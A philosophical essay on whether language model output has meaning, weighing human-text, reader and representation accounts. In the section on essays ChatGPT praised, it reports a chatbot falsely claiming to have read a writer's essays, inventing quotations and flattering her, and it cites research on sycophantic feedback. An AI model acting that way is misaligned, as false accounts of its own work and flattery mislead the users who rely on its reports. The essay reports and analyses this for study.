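The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses. She calls them a cultural technology, a way for people to access what others have worked out. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, sets out this view. They describe someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application as being in an indirect relationship with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's answers.

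A library catalogue helps you find a text but doesn't rewrite it, so Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price condenses an enormous amount of information about who wants what and who can supply it, and that buyers and sellers can act on it without understanding the rest. A builder who sees the price of copper rise learns that copper has become scarcer, although nobody composed the price as a message to builders. Prices also leave things out, such as the harm done by carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues likewise see a model's output as an incomplete summary of a body of writing too large for anyone to survey. People can reorganise this material by asking for an argument in plain language or in flowery metaphors.

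The comparison with prices answers part of the original puzzle, since prices are a familiar example of something informative that has no author. It gives less support to Farrell and colleagues' other claim, that models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents. They argue that people and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals, and that models are very far from doing so. But a system could pass on other people's knowledge and also have some of these capacities, so the label "cultural technology" doesn't rule the capacities out. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a later essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

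Post-training on ratings fits this view easily, because the raters and the users who write prompts are human. Training on checkable answers fits less well, because someone who uses a program the model learned to write this way is not relying only on what earlier programmers wrote.

### Grounding at second hand

A language model trained on text seems to be as badly off as Harnad's learner with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary, yet it writes sensibly about Paris. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid this grounding problem, rather than solve it, by working on text that people have already grounded.

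Floridi and colleagues describe two ways a person can answer a question: by consulting reliable texts and interpreting them, or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. But people also have a direct connection with the world that the model's route lacks. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow, and may have felt how cold it is. Writers also belong to a community that can ask them to justify what they say. By the time "Paris is the capital of France" gets into a corpus, people have connected its words with the city and the country. Because they were describing a shared world, the statistics of their writing reflect some of that world's structure.

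A model can use the structure, but Floridi and colleagues write that "inheritance is not possession". They argue that a model only goes from quoted words to other quoted words, whereas a person can go from the sentence "snow is white" to the claim that snow is white, and then check it by looking out of the window. They count a model's answer as a success if an ideally informed person could have drawn everything a reader takes from it out of reliable texts. A model can therefore match the grounding that people supplied or fall short of it, but it never adds any.

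This account makes two claims. The first is that people's contact with the world shaped the corpus, and that this is how a system with no such contact of its own can produce relevant and often true sentences. The second, that the model has no grounding at all, is much harder to accept. Most people know the capital of Mongolia only from books or conversation, and Floridi and colleagues concede that learning from other people's documents is one way a person connects "Paris" with Paris. They presumably think this works for people because a person who reads about one city has walked around others.

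The second claim is harder to defend when Floridi and colleagues extend it to models that process pictures. They argue that a photograph is still a representation that people made with a device, so a model trained on photographs is only matching one set of representations with another. But what a security camera records depends on who walks past it, and nobody has to describe the scene first. Eyes also send signals that the brain has to process. Floridi and colleagues ultimately base the difference between people and models on experience, so their argument will not persuade anyone who thinks a word can refer to a thing without it. The human-text account depends only on the first claim, so it does not require an answer to this question.

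### How a new sentence could inherit meaning

A library holds only sentences that somebody wrote, but a language model can also produce new ones. If all the meaning in a model's text is borrowed from human writing, it is not obvious where a new sentence gets its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald try to answer this by starting with a photocopier and working up to a language model.

They first distinguish a writer's own words from copies of them. The writer's words have basic meaning, which, by stipulation, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The copies have derivative meaning, which they get by coming, in the right way, from words that someone meant. A photocopy has derivative meaning, and so does the output of a program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand, because matching such a long sequence leads the program to copy passages from its corpus.

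Next they consider a program that copies single words at random from the corpus, much as Shannon did for his cruder imitation. Each word keeps its derivative meaning, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, but the words form a sentence only by chance. In the twelve-word two-capitals corpus, "Paris" and "France" occur once each, and "is", "the", "capital" and "of" occur twice each, so the chance that six draws will produce "Paris is the capital of France" is (1/12)² × (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 186,624. Even then, nothing in the process has connected the words with one another. Lederman and Mahowald judge that the individual words mean something but the string does not, just as sand dunes blown into the shape of a sentence do not make a statement.

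The third program replaces any names in a sentence with names drawn at random from the corpus. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might write "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it before, but Lederman and Mahowald consider it meaningful. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different parts of the corpus, but they fit together because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's grammatical structure.

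They call this causal sensitivity. Their rough test is whether the output would reliably have a property if the source material had it, and reliably lack the property if the source material lacked it. The name-swapping program passes this test for grammatical structure. The program that draws single words fails, because well-formed sentences in its corpus do not make its output well formed.

This approach can give different verdicts on identical strings. "Madrid is the capital of France" appeared earlier as a mistake by the model whose only input was the previous word, but the name-swapping program could also produce it, from "Paris is the capital of France". By Lederman and Mahowald's reasoning, the string is meaningful when the name-swapping program writes it, but probably not when the previous-word model does, because there "Madrid" affects the choice of "France" only through the words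 in between. They admit that such models are a borderline case. The difference in verdicts may seem strange, but anyone who distinguishes Luke's text message from the ants' trail already accepts something similar.

For a real language model, preserving grammar would not be enough. When other researchers replaced the words of real sentences with words of the same grammatical type, they got sentences such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that intelligibility has to carry over. They suggest that a model's new sentence has derivative meaning if its words inherit their meanings from the corpus and the model is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text. Their evidence is that models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly write intelligible text, and that a model trained on gibberish would, very plausibly,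 write gibberish. They did not train such a model, but the shuffled corpus at the end of the previous section illustrates the point.

The fact that a language model handles only numbers doesn't undermine this account. A photocopier responds to patches of light and dark, but it still reproduces pages of words. The output can also be false and still make sense, as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" does.

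Names that many people share are harder for this account to handle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model has one entry for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If a famous boxer accounts for most occurrences of the name in the corpus, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer. They raise this objection against a related theory of reference, but it is also a fair question for Lederman and Mahowald, who have a partial answer. They count the user's prompt as source material along with the corpus, so when the customer has given his own name, the chatbot's "Muhammad" can inherit its reference from the prompt.

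### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own proposal. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them under the invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody in the corpus had called Robespierre by that name, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

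A second task would support the point more strongly. The model draws a new picture from keyboard characters, names some of its parts, and describes the picture using those names. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but left the testing to later work.

If the invented names do refer, and a model's words have only borrowed meaning, then some person must have supplied the reference in another way. Lederman and Mahowald find none of the candidates satisfactory. The people who rated the model's answers might have supplied it, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that a model not trained on those ratings could do the task nearly as well. The developers might have supplied it by intending the model's words to mean something, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings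 to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about. But then the same program would use names meaningfully if it had been built as a chatbot, and meaninglessly if it had been built to calculate the probabilities of sentences.

Lederman and Mahowald argue against the idea that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the user intends the name to stand for whoever best fits the description. They judge that the name would still refer to him if a random process happened to generate the same prompt with no user behind it. They find it more promising to say that readers supply the reference, but that makes it hard to explain why words left in the sand by the wind should mean nothing.

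A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson defended interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. Supposing that the model has an intention helps to predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. By contrast, gravity explains an apple's fall better than a wish to reach the ground would, because it gives better predictions and is just as simple. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat the case as some evidence that models have intentions. They also credit rabbits and spiders with intentions, so they do not think that having them would make models especially clever.

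A defender of borrowed meaning could reply that people often invent names. Novelists rename the acquaintances they write about, reporters give their sources pseudonyms, and geometry textbooks call a point *P*. The corpus is full of passages in which a new name gets its reference from the description around it, so a model could learn that practice as it learns grammar. The words in GPT-4's description have derivative meaning and together fit one man, so the name could get its reference from them.

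But a description can fit Robespierre without being about him, as when a novelist gives Robespierre's life story to an invented character. When a person writes the description, their intention determines whom it is about. In GPT-4's case, the prompt could determine this, since the user asked for a real person. On that view, if the prompt were random, the name would refer to nobody, because there would be no user. Lederman and Mahowald recognise that one could deny reference in such cases, but one would then have to call some apparently meaningful text meaningless. That seems acceptable when nobody wrote the prompt.

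Even if the reply fails, most of the human-text account still holds. The invented name is a problem for the claim that all the meaning in a model's words is borrowed, but the account can still explain why the story of Marion Starlight makes sense, because people had already written about the committee, the Terror and the execution.

### The same corpus with other meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the claim that models are causally sensitive to the intelligibility of their training text. Replacing a corpus with gibberish makes it unintelligible but also changes its statistics, so the test cannot show which change affects the model. They propose changing the interpretation while holding the statistics fixed. Suppose the people who wrote the corpus spoke English*, a language with the syntax of English but a wildly different interpretation. A model trained on their writing would plausibly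 end up with exactly the same weights and output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the gibberish test changes two things at once, but their replacement does not remove intelligibility. Speakers of English* can understand the corpus as well as we understand ours, and they may understand the model's output too. Only the meanings of the words change. A photocopier is also insensitive to which meaning the words have. A copy of an English* page would look exactly like a copy of the matching English page, and it would mean whatever the English* page meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning, so insensitivity of this kind cannot be what deprives a model's output of meaning. They can still object that a model, unlike a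 photocopier, does not preserve its text, but that objection does not depend on English*.

It is also doubtful that speakers of English* would have written the same corpus. If "hot" and "cold" traded meanings and nothing else changed, people with our beliefs would write "Ice is hot" and "Put the milk in the fridge to keep it hot", and a model trained on their writing would have different weights. For them to write the original corpus, something else would have to change too. They might believe that ice burns, or live somewhere it does. The corpus would then reflect their beliefs or their world, and the model's output would suit them as well as ours suits us, as the human-text account predicts.

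Alternatively, other words could change their meanings to compensate. This is easy in a tiny corpus. If "Paris" trades meanings with "Madrid", and "France" with "Spain", both sentences of the two-capitals corpus remain true. If the corpus also includes "The Seine flows through Paris", then "Seine" has to change its meaning too, and soon so do the words for the river's length, its bridges and the sea it runs into. A corpus of trillions of words leaves very little room for an ordinary reinterpretation.

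They do leave room for an extraordinary one. In 1981 Hilary Putnam described how to change what all the words in a language refer to at once, while keeping every sentence true in exactly the same circumstances. Let "Paris" refer to Madrid, and let "lies on the Seine" apply to Madrid exactly when Paris lies on the Seine, with similar adjustments to every other phrase. People who spoke this language, English*, could share our beliefs and our world and write the same corpus. But they would have to find out about Paris before they could say anything about Madrid, so their writing would carry traces of the same facts as ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, though they say that nothing depends on this. By that standard, each sentence of English* expresses the same proposition as the matching sentence of English, and the two languages differ only in what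 the parts of their sentences refer to.

Still, English* shows that the weights alone cannot settle whether "Paris" stands for Paris or for Madrid. If anything does, it is where the corpus came from. The history of a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* includes Carson, and a reader who wonders what a sentence in it means is wondering what she meant. A new sentence from a language model uses words drawn from many writers, but nobody meant the sentence as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald think meaningful words and an inherited way of combining them are enough to make a sentence meaningful, as they are for "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think somebody must also have intended to say something with it.

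## The reader account: people supply the meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an intention because of ambiguous sentences like "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for an animal. Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her whole audience took it the other way.

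Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same thing in sentences without an ambiguous noun. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Even the meaning of a plain word depends on which language someone is speaking. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. Speakers can't mean whatever they like, because they need some reason to expect their audience to understand them. But where convention allows several meanings, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can determine which one is meant.

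This intention doesn't have to be conscious. Someone who knows both meanings of "bat" has a concept for each, and she intends one of the meanings if the concept for it leads her to say the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even this kind of intention, and conclude that the models' output has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it, much as they might with the ants' trail. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. You take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading answers your question and may teach you something, whereas the answer would be obviously false if it meant a baseball bat. On this view, people can learn from meaningless text by choosing the most useful reading. Hattiangadi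 and Schoubye seem to have done this themselves, since their discussion of Malik cites ChatGPT for the average height of a five-year-old boy.

### What happens to "bat" inside a model

A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. As part of their case against intentions in models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment, a claim that is easy to check. Even if this vector caused the model to write "bat", it couldn't make the word mean one thing rather than the other.

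This is true of the vectors that enter a transformer, but not of the ones it computes. Each layer of a transformer calculates new vectors from those of the layer before. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes how attention does this. Attention compares a word's vector with the vectors of the words around it, gives each of them a weight, and adds them up in proportion to their weights to get the word's new vector.

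In a simplified example, each word's vector has only two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "baseball" as (0, 2). The model compares two vectors by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the phrase "cave bat", "bat" scores 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 against itself and 1×2 + 1×0 = 2 against "cave". Equal scores give equal weights of ½, so the new vector for "bat" is ½(1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5). In "baseball bat", the same calculation turns the same starting vector for "bat" into (0.5, 1.5).

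Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such neat labels. Training also adjusts how the model makes the comparisons, and the calculation repeats through many layers. In a chatbot, a word's vector can draw only on the text before it. If the whole text is "A bat is stuck in the window", only "A" comes before "bat", and it doesn't show which kind of bat is meant. If a question about flying mammals came first, the model could use it to work out the meaning.

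*Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) reports that two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2, showed some ability to use context to tell a river bank from a financial one. *RAW-C* (2021) tested BERT and ELMo, another early model, on phrases such as "fruit bat", "furry bat" and "wooden bat". The models' vectors for a word reflected whether two uses had the same sense, but they barely distinguished pairs of unrelated senses, like the two for "bat", from pairs of related ones, like lamb the animal and lamb the meat.

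*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes a more recent study of three models: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers. By the final layers they had come back together, although the models' predictions continued to diverge. The researchers tested this pattern with interventions that included disabling layers. Anyone who measured only the last layer might have concluded that the models had lost the distinction.

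The claim about a single vector therefore can't show that models lack intentions. The unconscious kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe requires internal states that match a word's different meanings and help to explain what the speaker says. A model meets at least part of this requirement if its vectors separate the two senses and its predictions differ accordingly.

Part of their argument still holds. They point out that vectors, like words, are open to many interpretations, so two distinct states might still not be about animals and sports equipment. (The representation account addresses whether such states are about anything.) The vectors also differ only when the model's input differs. Two people could say the same sentence after identical conversations and mean different kinds of bat, but a text-only model would compute the same vectors both times. So some ambiguous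 outputs may have no definite meaning, which is a much weaker conclusion than that all output is meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the random draw that picks each token. Sita may choose freely among wordings, but they all express the same belief, whereas a model's candidate tokens can lead to incompatible answers. This difference matters when the model gives substantial probability to several answers, but the draw hardly matters when almost all the probability is on "Madrid".

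### Does a word need its writer's intention?

Even if models have no intentions, their output is meaningless only if words need an intention behind them to mean something. Mandelkern and Linzen think a word's history may be enough to give it meaning. Luke, who texted that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, may have read only one sentence about Peano, which was false. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. But his message is still about Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Putnam made a similar point about trees. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, since experts can tell them apart.

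A model's training text is full of words with histories like these. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's own words could refer in the same way, provided the model counts as part of the community, which they don't claim to have proved.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word takes an intention to use it as others do. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, roughly an intention to go along with the community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that going along with the community doesn't settle what "bat" means, because the community uses the word with both meanings.

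Grindrod thinks much of this debate has used the wrong test. Philosophers have theories of how a thought or perception comes to be about something, and separate theories of how a word does. He argues that, by the theories of thought, predicting tokens doesn't give a model states that are about the world. But a word belongs to a language that already exists. People may have needed intentions to set up that language's conventions, but may not need a new intention each time they follow them.

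Others hold that a model can acquire the right connection to the world later, when people rate its answers for truth. Grindrod, writing in 2024, found it odd that such a marginal stage of training should decide whether a system has meaning, but post-training has grown since then. Søgaard (2025) objects in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that if a model were already so good that the ratings changed nothing, it would be identical to an unrated copy, yet on this view only the rated one could refer to things. This objection will not worry anyone who thinks history determines reference, since they already accept that Luke's words and the ants' trail can look alike and differ in meaning.

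Grindrod tries out two theories of linguistic meaning. One is Gareth Evans's, which distinguishes the producers of a name, who deal directly with the person or thing it names, from its consumers, who rely on information already in circulation. Aristotle's acquaintances were producers of his name, and everyone alive today is a consumer. Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers. He has to modify the theory to say this, because Evans required speakers to intend to join a particular naming practice.

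Ruth Millikan's theory needs less adjustment. She held that a word means what it does because people kept repeating it for a purpose it served. The ants' trail plays no part in that history, but Grindrod argues that a language model does, because pretraining makes it sensitive to the conditions in which people used each word. He accepts that two problems remain open: how an ambiguous word gets one meaning without an intention behind it, and what a word like "that" refers to.

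### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić offer answers to both in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). They start from three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' words have meaning, words have meaning only if their producer has the right intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second and argue that it fails for people too.

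Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her sentence is false and she loses the point, even though she never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

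Stone and Stojnić conclude that meaning depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and where that word came from. On their view, "racket" the noise and "racket" the sports equipment are two words with separate histories. In the training text, some occurrences of "racket" appear near "tennis" and "serve", and others near "din" and "awful". Lowering the loss pushes the vectors for these two groups in different directions, so a trained model can select one word or the other without intending anything.

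This also explains the judgement about Sita. She selected the word for the animal, so she said something false, whatever her listeners thought. Her intention and her selection agree, so we can't tell from this example which of them matters. In the contestant's slip they differ, and most people would presumably judge what was said by the selection.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a reply, though. They hold that a speaker's intention determines which of the meanings allowed by convention a word has, and convention doesn't allow "rats" to mean cats. The contestant also intends to speak English. Her slip shows that a word can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but not that words can have meaning when their producer intends nothing.

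Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program, whose output counts as a move even though the program has no intention of following the rules. But the output may count as a move because the players accept it as one, which is close to the view that readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's text.

Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to, without relying on the speaker's intention. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if "her" referred to Reagan, even when the speaker obviously means Thatcher. The sentence's structure seems to determine the referent despite the speaker's intention. But "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. "Him" is Phil if Liz is reacting to Phil, and Stanley if she is joining in. Stone and Stojnić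 say that each reading has its own underlying structure. Something still has to determine which structure a chatbot's sentence has, so the problem of "bat" also arises for whole sentences.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that reference requires an intention but attributes that intention to the people who design the system. For example, a bank's computer can send a message to "Samuel" that refers to one of two Samuels who share an email account, even though no employee had either of them in mind. Stone and Stojnić object that the designers of an ordinary automatic letter decide what information it should convey, whereas a chatbot's engineers don't decide what it will write.

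### The essays ChatGPT praised

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT said it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". When she supplied a link, it called the essay "a stunning piece". She grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading her work. It claimed to have read every word, and it quoted lines she had not written. Later it apologised, saying it could usually open articles on one site but not on another. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the articles on either site.

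They argue that Guinzburg's complaint makes sense only if ChatGPT's sentences meant something. If its sentence "I am actually reading them" were meaningless, it couldn't be false. People who call the output "flattery" or "hallucination" also assume that it has content to compare with the facts. They think text needs little to be meaningful, so a system without a mind can produce meaningful text, which may still be false or manipulative.

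Hattiangadi and Schoubye can describe the episode in their own terms. They define hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, and ChatGPT's claims certainly were. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome and worry that, taken far enough, they would leave even human speech with no meaning except what listeners give it. But a cumbersome description can still be accurate, so the case doesn't refute the reader account.

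Guinzburg's case shows that readers have little freedom in interpreting a text, so even ersatz meaning depends on much more than the reader's imagination. If she could have chosen any reading she liked, she could have picked one that made ChatGPT's assurance true, but the words had no such meaning in English. A reader can choose between two conventional meanings of "bat", but the conventions came from other people, and the model learned its words from their writing.

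### How much readers can add

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that caricatured a psychotherapist. It used simple rules to turn people's own words into questions. Someone who typed that they were unhappy at work might be asked why they were unhappy at work. Weizenbaum reported that users felt they were talking to a sympathetic person. Douglas Hofstadter later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to people's tendency to believe that programs that use language have much more complicated abilities than they do.

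ELIZA is a nearly pure case of readers supplying the meaning. Its users brought the subject, the facts and most of the sympathy. A therapist's questions suited the program because they require almost no knowledge of the world. The same rules would have been little use for answering factual questions, such as what the capital of Spain is.

Today's chatbots are far more sophisticated, but their wording can encourage the same mistake. ChatGPT's promise to read like an editor encouraged Guinzburg to imagine one. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots give warmer feedback on work that the user cares about and often abandon correct answers when challenged. Raters often prefer a convincing reply that supports their mistake to one that corrects it. Training on ratings can therefore lead chatbots to produce more of the text that readers are likely to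 credit with too much understanding. The reports about ELIZA and Guinzburg's conversation show that people can imagine understanding where there is little or none, but they don't show how often this happens.

Readers' generosity also can't explain every success. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein needed a camp for his children on two odd days, when the ones he had used before were closed. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and he enrolled his children in one. A generous reader can find wisdom in a vague remark, but generosity can't make a camp exist or a computer program run. It also can't affect a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, regardless of what the author might have meant.

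A reader who chooses between two meanings of "bat" supplies 1 bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Producing a correct ten-digit phone number would take about 33 bits (log₂ 10¹⁰) if all such numbers were equally likely. When a parent dials the number a chatbot gave for a camp and gets through, the parent has supplied none of those 33 bits.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain true beliefs from chatbots. Ersatz meaning describes how a reader gets from a string of characters to a belief, but it doesn't explain why the belief is so often true. Readers could pretend just as fully that a competent speaker had written the ants' trail, but they would have no reason to expect a camp named in it to exist.

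## The representation account: models track what they write about

The representation account explains a language model's successes by proposing that the model has internal states that stand for what the text is about, and that these states help produce the text. Similarly, a parent who dials a camp's number and gets through would normally assume that whoever supplied the number knew it or had looked it up. If the account is right, the phrase "without understanding it" in the puzzle is false or at least too strong.

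Representing something takes more than storing words about it. A phone book contains the camp's number but doesn't track the camp. A street map does represent a city. Its lines correspond to the streets, and a tourist who uses them to choose her turns reaches her destination because the correspondence is good. With a map of another city, she would get lost. A defender of the representation account has to show that something inside the model works the way the map does.

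### Arguments from success

Some arguments for such states rely on a model's success rather than on looking inside it. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extend the realist argument to AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. On this argument, AlphaFold2's record would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to whatever gives proteins their shapes. The three conclude only that if the argument is sound for scientific theories, it is sound for AI. Van Fraassen's selectionist reply doesn't explain what makes a surviving system succeed.

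*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a weaker version, in which a model's success is evidence only for "quasi-representations", states that would count as representations if they were also about something. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts weather worldwide. You could accept that a state inside GraphCast matches a storm, and that the match explains an accurate forecast, without deciding whether the state is *about* the storm.

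Neither example is a language model. A weather forecast succeeds by matching the weather, whereas a model in pretraining succeeds by matching what people wrote. So the argument supports the claim that models have states that fit patterns in human writing. A further argument is needed to show that those states also track the cities and camps people were writing about.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from everyday observations of a chatbot. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it tells you, they take it at face value that it understood the question. They then use the connections between mental concepts to infer other mental states. A system that understands and answers questions presumably has beliefs to answer from, and a system that acts on its beliefs presumably has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

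Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of rebutting bad arguments against it. They answer the common claim that a language model is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, yet nobody infers that it is just linen and cotton and therefore worthless. A more careful sceptic might add that autocompletion explains everything the model does. The sceptic then either counts understanding questions as part of "everything", which concedes the point, or leaves it out, which assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

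They also object to treating poor performance as evidence that a model has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

These replies rebut the arguments they target, but they aren't positive evidence that ChatGPT understands. That evidence has to come from the observation that ChatGPT understood the question, which proponents of the reader account dispute, and ELIZA's users would have reported something similar. Cappelen and Dever can answer that ELIZA fails as soon as someone asks it for a fact, whereas ChatGPT's behaviour is coherent over a much wider range. But Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up every reply, would behave just as well. If Blockhead doesn't understand anything, behaviour alone can't show whether ChatGPT does. An obvious next step is to study the model's inner workings, although Cappelen and Dever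 argue that this can't reveal its mental states.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

Another argument for the representation account comes from Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading designers of today's models. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) report and then qualify it in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Sutskever's example is a detective story that ends just before the detective names the murderer. Predicting the name reliably requires working out who had a motive and who was lying, not just guessing "the butler" because butlers are often guilty in such stories. Sutskever concludes that a system that predicts text well enough must have understood the reality behind it.

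The argument goes from prediction to understanding by way of compression. A program can store a token whose surprise is 2 bits in about 2 bits of a file, so better predictions make the file shorter. The total length is

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*),

where *L*(*M*) is the length of a description of the model and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the length of the data once you have the model.

In the two-capitals example, the model whose input was only the previous word needed 2 bits per sentence, and the model that paired each city with its country needed 1. Suppose describing the better model takes 40 extra bits. For 1,000 sentences, the weaker model needs 2,000 bits for the data, and the better one needs 1,000 plus the extra 40. Including which city goes with which country makes the total description shorter once there are more than 40 sentences.

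Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding a subject makes compression possible, but they deny that the two are the same. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws that help predict where Venus will be next month. A clever stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating their recurring terms, but that version would exploit a pattern in the notation rather than in the planets, and it wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be. A language model might likewise compress its corpus by exploiting patterns in the world, in English grammar or in the habits of people who write online. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that predictive success alone doesn't show which of these patterns a model exploits.

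Another gap in the argument is that the pretraining loss corresponds to *L*(*D*|*M*) and doesn't count the length of the model itself. A large enough network could in principle lower its loss by memorising the corpus. But training sometimes moves from memorising to something more compact. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The network had long since memorised its examples, but as training continued it suddenly began to get new cases right. Researchers call this "grokking", and measures of the network's complexity usually fall when it happens. So gradient descent can find a general rule even though the loss doesn't require one, but whether it has done so for a particular subject depends on the network.

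### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have two main ways to find out what a model's internal states represent. They can train a *probe*, a small program, to read some property from the model's internal vectors. Or they can *intervene* by changing the vectors and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

In the simplified "bat" example, the vector was (1.5, 0.5) in "cave bat" and (0.5, 1.5) in "baseball bat", with the number for animals first. A probe could subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for the animal and −1 for the equipment, so you can tell from the sign which kind of bat the text is about. An intervention would swap the two numbers after "cave bat" and let the model continue. If the model then wrote about innings when it would otherwise have written about wings, the numbers helped determine the output.

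Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who gave the names of colours to BERT and two related models. Words for similar colours, such as violet and purple, tended to produce similar activity in the models, and the pattern of similarities matched human colour perception to a modest but statistically significant degree. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from activity in Llama-2 and Pythia.

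A probe has to be trained, so it may learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, checked for this. He trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot, then trained a probe to read the robot's position and direction from the model's activity. Next he redefined the commands and tested whether a probe could read the robot's altered movements from the same activity. If the probe had been computing the answer itself, it should have done about as well with the new meanings. It did worse, which suggests that the model's activity already carried the robot's real position.

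Even a good probe can find information that the model never uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard, which shows the state of a game but doesn't affect it. Changing the representation and observing the output gives stronger evidence, because it can show that the model uses the information. This evidence is strongest when researchers predict a specific new output, since crude damage to a network will usually change the output somehow.

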